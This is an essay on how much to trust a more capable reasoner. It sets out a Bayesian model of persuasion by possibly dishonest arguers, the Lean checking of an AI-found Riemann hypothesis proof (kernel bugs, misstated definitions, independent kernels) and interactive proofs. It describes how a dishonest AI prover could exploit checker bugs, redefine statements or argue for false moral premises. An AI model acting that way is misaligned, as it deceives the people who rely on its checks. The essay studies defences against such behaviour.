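# Checkable proofs and uncheckable moral arguments: when to believe a more capable reasoner

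## When is being persuaded evidence that a conclusion is true?

Someone convinced by a much more capable reasoner's argument has to decide how strongly that counts as evidence for the conclusion. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, and their terms are useful here. A *prover* makes a claim and offers support for it. A *verifier* is the person or program that decides whether to accept the claim. The prover may be far more capable than the verifier, and nobody assumes that it is trustworthy. When the claim is mathematical, a weak verifier can often protect itself almost completely against a strong and dishonest prover, but nobody has found a comparable protection for moral claims.

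### Hard to find, easy to check

The simplest example is factoring, which means writing a number as a product of smaller ones. Most people would need several minutes to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but much less time to check it.

With bigger numbers, finding the factors takes vastly more work than checking them. In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a series that the security company RSA had issued as challenges. Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software, and Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the number and its two 135-digit factors, which any laptop can multiply in an instant. A reader can partly check the answer by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391,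 and RSA-896 does end in 391.

The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover found the answer. Earlier the same month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and claimed that it divides RSA-260, another number in the series. Lu said almost nothing about the method except for a remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil and paper. One division was enough to confirm the claim, as Hall points out in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

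No published method lets ordinary computers factor the much larger numbers that protect internet traffic. An unpublished one might exist, since Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, but didn't name the schemes. Even so, a faster way of finding factors would leave them just as easy to check.

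A good checking procedure has two properties. It has *completeness* if the verifier accepts true claims that come with proper support, and *soundness* if the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Suppose a verifier compares only the final three digits, as above. A wild guess at the factors would seldom pass, but a forger who knew the test would pass every time by picking any two numbers that end in 919 and 489. The test therefore lacks soundness, which requires protection against deliberate forgery and not only against wrong guesses. Multiplying the factors out in full gives both properties, because false factors never produce the right product.

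### Weighing the fact of being convinced

Being convinced is an observation, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out what an observation is worth. The key quantity is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds describe belief before an observation, and posterior odds describe belief after it. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test. In a group of patients, one is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 4, or about a 43% chance of sickness. If the test came back positive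 equally often for both groups, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a positive result would not change the odds.

The test can also be an argument. An *arguer* is a prover that offers ordinary arguments instead of proofs. If an arguer can convince people of anything, its listeners will be convinced whether the conclusion is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2019) treats arguments for unorthodox theories of ancient history this way. Alexander expects a false theory to sound just as good as a true one, and so is ready to agree that an argument makes complete sense and still reject its conclusion.

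The online post *could a superintelligence out argue a doomer* reflects the opposite intuition. It imagines a superintelligent AI trying to talk a committed pessimist out of expecting AI to cause catastrophe, using only persuasion, with no bribes, threats or tampering with the brain. The post reasons that if the AI can rationally convince the pessimist, catastrophe is probably unlikely. This inference is fine if "rationally" means that the pessimist would not have been convinced had the conclusion been false. But the pessimist then needs some way to tell this kind of persuasion from the other kind, and the two may feel identical.

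### A small model of honesty

In practice, listeners are unsure whether an arguer is honest. Let *h* be the probability that the arguer is honest. An honest arguer argues for a conclusion if and only if it is true, while a dishonest arguer argues for it with probability *q* whether or not it is true. Whenever either kind argues for the conclusion, the listener is convinced.

Suppose a listener hears the case for some conclusion and comes away persuaded. If the conclusion is true, the probability of this is *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*, because either kind of arguer might have made the case. If the conclusion is false, only a dishonest arguer would have made it, and the probability is (1 − *h*)*q*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

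1 + *h* / ((1 − *h*)*q*)

| *h* | *q* | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 0 | any above 0 | 1 | 10% (no change) |

The formula includes nothing about the argument itself, so the ratio would be the same if the arguer had only stated the conclusion. When every case is equally convincing, following the reasoning provides no more evidence than taking the arguer's word, although it surely feels as if it does.

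The ratio depends heavily on *q*, the chance that a dishonest arguer would push the conclusion. If the arguer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the ratio is 101 when *q* is 1 in 100 and 2 when *q* is 1. So an argument from the same doubtful adviser can be strong evidence on a matter where the adviser has no stake and nearly useless where it has one.

An argument for a surprising conclusion should also make the listener doubt the arguer's honesty. With *h* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 again, a conclusion that the listener gave a 1% chance rises to about 16% after the argument, while the probability that the arguer is honest falls from 90% to about 15%. The listener is right to move a little toward the conclusion, but should now think the argument is probably a trick.

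The model leaves things out, and the most serious omission is honest error. Real honest arguers argue for what they believe, and some of what they believe is false. If an honest arguer gets a question of this kind wrong with probability *m*, the ratio becomes

(*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*q*) / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)*q*)

When *m* is 0.2, the ratio in the first row of the table falls from 19 to about 3.3. Even a listener certain of the arguer's honesty gets a ratio of only 4. We can estimate *m* for weather forecasts by counting the misses, but ethics has no agreed record of hits and misses, because nobody can test moral judgements without using moral judgement.

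The assumption that every arguer always convinces is also too strong for any arguer that exists today. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 argues that an arguer with ordinary resources often can't build a convincing case for a false claim, so a convincing case is some evidence even if the arguer picked the conclusion in advance. This seems right, and it corrects Alexander's policy as a general rule. Suppose a thoroughly dishonest arguer can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A convincing case from this arguer has a likelihood ratio of 3, even with *h* at zero. But it is evidence only because the arguer sometimes fails. As the arguer's skill grows, both percentages approach 100 and the ratio falls toward 1.

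Greater capability therefore has two opposing effects on how strongly an argument supports its conclusion. A more capable arguer presumably makes fewer honest mistakes, which makes its arguments stronger evidence, but it also fails less often to persuade when it argues for something false, which makes them weaker evidence. At the limit, neither kind of failure occurs and the first, simple formula applies. The strength of the evidence then depends on *h* and *q*, two facts about the arguer's motives that are hard for a listener to find out.

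### What a check changes

Suppose the verifier applies a procedure that is complete, and sound with error rate *e*, instead of relying on the feeling of conviction. A properly supported true claim always passes, and a false one passes with probability at most *e*, whatever the prover tries. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore about 1/*e* or higher, even if the prover is certainly dishonest (*h* = 0). With an error rate of one in a thousand, a pass raises the 10% belief in the table to 99%, whereas the always-convincing arguer with the same motives left it at 10%.

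Some chance that the prover is honest helps. In the simple model the two ratios multiply, so a prover with *h* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5 that passes this check has a ratio of 19,000. But a verifier that trusts the check does not need to trust the prover's honesty.

The figure of 1/*e* assumes that a dishonest prover presents a claim equally often whether it is true or false. If the prover is ten times as likely to present the claim when it is false, the ratio falls by a factor of ten, and if it presents only false claims, every claim that passes is false. Soundness still limits such a prover to succeeding in at most a fraction *e* of its attempts, so a verifier who can make *e* small enough need not worry about which claims the prover chooses to present. For factoring, *e* is zero and the problem does not arise unless the computer makes an error.

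### The parts of a moral argument

AI systems have made the contrast between proof and persuasion a practical one. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, worked with Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians can accept such a proof by checking it, increasingly with software called proof assistants, without having to judge Claude's character. People also bring moral questions to AI systems. If these systems come to reason much better than people do, their moral arguments may become both wiser and harder to resist. Even a well-meaning system could settle on mistaken principles and convince everyone of them.

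Still, a moral argument is not one solid lump, and parts of it may be open to checking. Suppose an adviser argues that a hospital should stop buying a drug that gives dying patients a few more weeks, and should spend the money on a screening programme. The argument has four parts:

- **Its logic:** whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Once someone has written the premises out precisely enough, a program can check this, with no need to trust the adviser.
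- **Its facts:** how many weeks the drug adds, how many cancers the screening would catch, what each costs. Other people can measure these things, though slowly and with errors of their own.
- **Its moral premises:** perhaps that a year of life counts the same whoever gets to live it.
- **Its weighing of considerations:** whether the years gained by screening outweigh what the hospital owes to patients already in its care. Someone could accept every premise about what matters and still disagree about how much.

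The moral premises and the weighing have no test like multiplication, so a listener can only ask whether they seem right, and a skilled arguer can make them seem right. *Informativeness and Persuasiveness* observes that, in general, someone who makes an argument only asserts its premises, and the only direct evidence this gives a listener is that the arguer asserted them. If a listener accepts a premise on the arguer's word, any conclusion deduced from it also depends on the arguer's word, even if the deduction is flawless.

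Checking only part of an argument therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Even if the logic and facts of the hospital argument pass perfect checks, a dishonest adviser can still support a false conclusion by putting the error in a moral premise or in the weighing. If the adviser can make any premise seem right, the likelihood ratio for the whole argument is again 1, and being persuaded is no evidence that the conclusion is true. But the checks narrow down where the error can be, and a hospital board that knows it is being asked to treat all years of life as equal can at least debate that premise.

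## How can people accept a machine's proof that nobody has read?

A hospital board can check only parts of an argument about drugs and screening, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, from the axioms to the conclusion. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as computer code, with no readable paper. Experts vouched for it the next day, although nobody had read it through.

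### How a proof assistant works

A *formal proof* includes every step, even those mathematicians usually leave out because a colleague can fill them in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps for people to check by hand, so they write it in a *proof assistant*, software that lets a computer check it. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, but there are others, such as Isabelle and Rocq.

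A simple example is the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number. If *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. To check this, a computer needs the rule that lets us replace *a* with 2*m*, the distributive law and the definition of "even". At each step it compares the line in the proof with the line that the rule permits, regardless of why anyone chose that step.

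A Lean user, who may be a person or an AI system, writes short commands such as "simplify this expression", and a large body of software expands them into a complete *proof object* that contains every such step. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the proof object. In Lean's logic, every statement is a "type" and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. The larger software can be complicated and full of mistakes, because a mistake there should only produce a proof object that the kernel rejects.

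Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, treats all of that outer software as untrusted by design. Some users have suggested weakening Lean's commands so that nobody can use them to write certain cheats. De Moura (2026) answers in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that someone could bypass the commands, for example by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own.

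Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the finder has to choose the steps. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten permitted moves at each. There are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many for a blind search, but the checker has only 50 steps to look at. Mathematicians and AI systems narrow the search with ideas, sometimes brilliant ones, about which moves are promising, but the checker doesn't need those ideas. Checking is routine, though it can be slow if a step contains a long calculation.

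For decades the obstacle was how much work it took to write formal proofs. Hales, who led a project to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that it took about 20 work-years to produce some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. New proofs can also build on any of the nearly 300,000 theorems now in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

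### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points of the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the archive has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments for human readers. Alpöge's note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. It credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to adapt a method that had settled a similar problem in a simpler setting. Alpöge also admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

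Alpöge held back a prose version of the proof. The note gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, but a few days later Alpöge called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So experts could vouch for Alpöge's proof without having read it, but still didn't know whether Masullo's was right even though they could read it.

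### Four questions for a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, published a guide to such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI system. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof. Much of the detail comes from Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran checks on the first day.

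Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. This was unusually easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the definition in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, if *s* is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition has to exclude 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

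People can check whether the code compiles, but its size makes this hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Alpöge's code is even longer. Sutherland compiled all of it without errors on the day of release, and by the next day dozens of people had done the same.

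The code must also prove the statement that people think it proves. A dishonest prover could change a definition somewhere in 17 million lines so that "the Riemann hypothesis" meant something easy to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. A prover could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the familiar axiom of choice.

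Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The main defence is to check the proof again with other kernels, which different people have written, often in other programming languages. Sutherland's results from 20 November include three of these:

| Program | What it processed | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
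| Lean's own kernel | every file, one at a time | no rejections | about 18:17 |
| nanoda | the whole exported proof | accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche | the whole exported proof | accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | every file, one at a time | no rejections | about 21:55 |

The "exported proof" is one 62-gigabyte file that holds the proof object and no runnable code, so it could not interfere with the programs that checked it. Five of the 175,187 files reached lean4lean's limit on calculation steps and passed when Sutherland raised it.

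The communities announced "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, shortly before the last checks finished. Lean's own kernel had checked every file, but Maier reports that its slower check of the whole exported proof was still running on the morning of 22 November. Buzzard was waiting for a full run of Comparator, the official tool that compares the statements and then checks the proof.

A much shorter proof soon made the wait less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this edition passed a full Comparator run the next day. The run took five hours, and all six kernels it used accepted the proof.

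Claude helped to find the proof, helped both Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks, and wrote con-leche. If everyone had relied on Claude's reports, the checks would have added little. But Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint for each file and the commands to run. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes, and people who distrust con-leche can use a kernel that Claude had no part in writing.

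### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anybody intended. Buzzard illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is:

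for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

This slip would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the "theorem" would be true only because it applied to nothing. The kernel would rightly accept a one-line proof.

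Lean code sometimes proves less than a reader might assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Of the 290 results that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main theorem.

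Other statements are correct as far as anyone knows, but too long for people to check easily. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement alone takes around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, from a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He observes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it.

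A completed proof is decent evidence against honest mistakes in the definitions, since a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is much weaker evidence against a dishonest prover, who could choose definitions that make the theorem easy. The verifier is safest when it fixes the statement before the prover starts, or at least takes it from a source outside the prover's control, such as mathematicians' existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

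There is also a way to test a statement by its consequences. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be:

sum of the divisors of *n* < *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, for every whole number *n* above 5,040

Here γ is a constant, about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers obtained this inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof, and that the combination passed a full Comparator run. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so the result about divisors would stand even if Mathlib's definition of that function had some subtle fault. Many more people can also check what the inequality means.

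Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs, tries to organise this work for results in general. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician on its scientific advisory board, describes the procedure (Tao (2026), in *Palomar*). The submitter supplies a proof of any length, a description in ordinary language, and a short, readable file with the formal statement. A program checks mechanically that the proof establishes exactly what is in the short file. A large language model then judges whether the description matches the formal statement, though its verdict can vary between runs. This reduces what a person would have to read from perhaps millions of lines to about a page, but a person or a machine still has to use judgement on that page.

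### When the kernel has a bug

In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Ramana Kumar had made it with the help of AI. Lothar Collatz guessed that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has found an exception, and Kumar's disproof didn't contain one.

The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so that part could contain a faulty expression. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. This was the most serious kind of bug a kernel can have, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who knew of the bug could have "proved" anything, much as a forger who knew the three-digit test for factors could pass it every time.

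De Moura and colleagues published a fix within an hour of the report. More worryingly, nanoda, the main external kernel, had also accepted the false proof. It had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but Kumar's proof passed the older version. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help if users keep both up to date, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each. That seems fair, but a capable prover can look for a bug in each kernel and build one proof that exploits both, so their failures can't be treated as independent chances. Kernels can also share bugs, and lean4lean had the same one as the official kernel because part of it is a translation of that kernel.

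Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who first developed Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic principles and use them to construct features such as recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Lean builds more of these features into its kernel, and the bug was in one of them. Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

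De Moura's account, published two days later, comes close to supplying one. An OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for flaws. It found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search, not from a proof someone had put forward, so Paulson's point about the historical record may still hold. But a second kernel clearly can catch what the first misses. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler ones.

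Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an AI system cheat like this without being asked to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the worry theoretical, but adds that AI systems became very good at finding bugs just as they started to write enormous proofs. Lean's manual still classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", a category for code that may try to deceive the user.

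### Can Claude's kernel check Claude's proof?

Breitner's answer was a kernel that comes with its own proof of correctness. Lean began shipping two such kernels in October 2026. The first is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that "consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. That is, all the accepted statements can be interpreted together as truths about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

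This may look circular. Claude found the Riemann proof and also wrote a kernel that accepted it. Also, con-leche is a backup in case Lean's official kernel is faulty, but the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent.

Claude's honesty doesn't matter here, because nobody accepted the consistency proof on Claude's word. With con-leche, users still depend on the official kernel, but only to have checked the consistency proof correctly, instead of every proof that anyone ever submits. If con-leche did accept a proof of a contradiction, the theorem that it never does so would be false, and the official kernel would have accepted a false theorem. For that to happen, the official kernel would need to have a bug, and the consistency proof would have to rely on it, by accident or design. The proof is public, so people can study it and check it with other kernels.

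Some trust is still necessary. The consistency proof assumes that set theory is free of contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that mathematics can't remove every assumption of this kind, since no consistent system of the usual sort can prove its own consistency. People must also read the formal statement of consistency and agree that it means what they want, as with the misstated Fermat theorem. Finally, they must trust the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against a fault there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. This second verified kernel, con-ron, uses a different compiler. An invalid proof could pass both kernels only by exploiting the same fault in two unrelated pieces of software, or two different faults at once.

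### Lean proofs and the papers beside them

Most readers will see that a paper comes with a Lean proof but never look at the code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't certify the paper's argument, even when the theorem is the same.

They give the example of the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gives a chatbot a wrong proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asks for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot finds the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returns a valid Lean proof. The kernel accepts it, but the user's own argument is still wrong.

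The same thing can happen with research papers because of how AI systems produce these translations. The system drafts a Lean proof using the paper as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the draft proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it still follows the paper. If the paper has a mistake, the system can only succeed by departing from the paper.

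Bastounis and colleagues find such departures in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and says that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite values in a finite time. OpenAI released a long paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, and the results differ because the terms shrink with the third power of frequency in the paper and with the fourth power in Lean.

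At another point, the paper and the Lean code both bound a quantity that involves the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how far apart two solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference between them varies, and it is proved differently. Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they want it to go through the same peer review as any other paper.

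A Lean proof of a paper's theorem is some evidence that the paper's written argument is sound, though it is no guarantee and supports the argument much less than the theorem. Saying that the process may offer no confidence in the argument therefore goes a little too far. Suppose a reader gives a new paper a 70% chance of being sound, a 20% chance of reaching a true theorem by a faulty argument and a 10% chance of reaching a false theorem. A Lean proof of the theorem rules out the last possibility. If a Lean proof was equally likely in the other two cases, the chance that the paper is sound rises to 70/90, or about 78%.

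A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also show that doing so is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text. But this result concerns the worst case. Just as people can often tell whether a particular program will stop, they can often tell whether a particular lemma matches its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from an AI model.

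Authors are in a better position than strangers to make such comparisons, because they know what each lemma is for and can notice when the Lean version states a different one. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor now uses Lean to check and improve his own research, and gives instructions for others who want to do so with a commercial AI model (Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*). Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoids the problem in another way, since there was no paper for the Lean code to differ from.

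But prose versions are now appearing. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code where the prose is incomplete. Readers who find the guide convincing will be responding to its prose, which no kernel has checked. The same would be true of people convinced by an AI adviser's friendly explanation of a formal proof.

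### What people gain from a proof they don't understand

On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them. All three had relied heavily on AI and had Lean proofs. A proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was the most digested because it came with a paper that people can read. A proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force on the fluid came second. Its general strategy was clear, but its paper still needed rewriting to a professional standard. The Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof existed only in Lean, and Tao expected that digesting it would take some time.

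The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede explain how a proof can now give certainty without understanding (De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*). A proof in the logical sense is something that a mechanical procedure can check. A proof in the intelligible sense gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use again. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede would call the result an answer but not yet a solution.

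Knowing the answer is still very useful. Thousands of published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption knowing only that the hypothesis holds.

Mathematicians who want to take the subject further need to understand the proof. Alpöge's theorems cover the zeta function and a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians expect a similar hypothesis to hold for much broader families. Someone who understood the proof could judge whether its method might work there, and which parts would have to change. Readers can learn none of this from the kernel's verdict, and very little from millions of uncommented lines. Sernau and colleagues have therefore also released an edition meant for reading, at about 300,000 lines, and Rubinstein's guide is another attempt to make the proof understandable.

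This work may take years, as it has with some difficult human proofs. Mathematicians can wait, because they no longer need to understand the proof to know that the theorem is true. But when people judge a moral argument, they usually have only their own understanding to rely on.

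## How can a weak verifier check a claim too large to read through?

A kernel has to check every step of a proof, and for the Riemann hypothesis those steps filled a 62-gigabyte file. For some kinds of claim, nobody knows how to write a proof short enough for any computer to check. A weak verifier can still check many of these claims if it can question the prover.

### Proofs that need a conversation

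Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, compared proofs "written down in a book" with proofs "explained in class". A book's writer has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer can wait for the class to ask. They formalized the classroom kind as an *interactive proof*, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages. The verifier chooses its questions partly by tossing coins and tolerates a tiny chance of accepting a false claim.

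*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example with two networks, each a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that no renumbering of the points would turn one network into the other. With only 20 points, there are more than 10¹⁸ renumberings to rule out, and nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair.

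The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ in more than their numbering, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they differ only in numbering, the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim that the networks differ therefore survives one question with probability 1/2, and 20 questions with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

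When computer scientists say that a verifier catches a false claim "with high probability", the probability comes entirely from the verifier's own coin tosses, not from an assumption that most claims are true or most provers are honest. A one-in-a-million chance of error, for example, applies to each false claim separately, even when the prover is the cleverest possible liar. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its coins. If the prover could see them, it would answer every question correctly and the protocol would no longer catch false claims.

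The usual definition of an interactive proof allows the verifier to be wrong up to a third of the time. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) explain that this figure is arbitrary, because the verifier can repeat the whole protocol and take the majority result, which quickly makes errors as rare as desired.

### Sum-check by hand

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol* in 1990. With it, a verifier can check the total of a sum that has far too many terms to add up. A sum with four terms is enough to show how it works. Let

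g(x, y) = x + 2xy

and add up its values with x and y each equal to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. The prover claims that it is 5.

All the arithmetic takes place in the *field of 101 elements*, where the only numbers are the integers from 0 to 100. A larger result is reduced by subtracting 101 until it falls in that range. Because 101 is prime, equations for straight lines behave much as they do in school algebra.

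In round 1, the verifier asks the prover to sum g over y only, leaving x as an unknown, X. The correct answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for X in whatever it receives and checks that the results add up to the claimed total. The correct answer gives 0 + 4 = 4, so a prover that has falsely claimed 5 can't use it. It sends 5X instead, which passes because 0 + 5 = 5.

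Now the verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, the *challenge*, and puts it in place of X. The expressions 5X and 4X differ by X, so they agree only at 0. Unless the challenge is 0, the liar must defend a new false claim. Suppose the verifier draws 10. The liar's expression gives 50, so the liar must now claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50, when the true total is 40.

**Round 2.** The verifier asks for g(10, Y), with Y left as an unknown. The correct answer is 10 + 20Y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 40 instead of the required 50, so the liar must again send a false one. It sends 10 + 30Y, which passes because 10 + 40 = 50. The verifier draws 7 as its second challenge. At 7, the liar's expression gives 10 + 210 = 220, which is 18 in this field.

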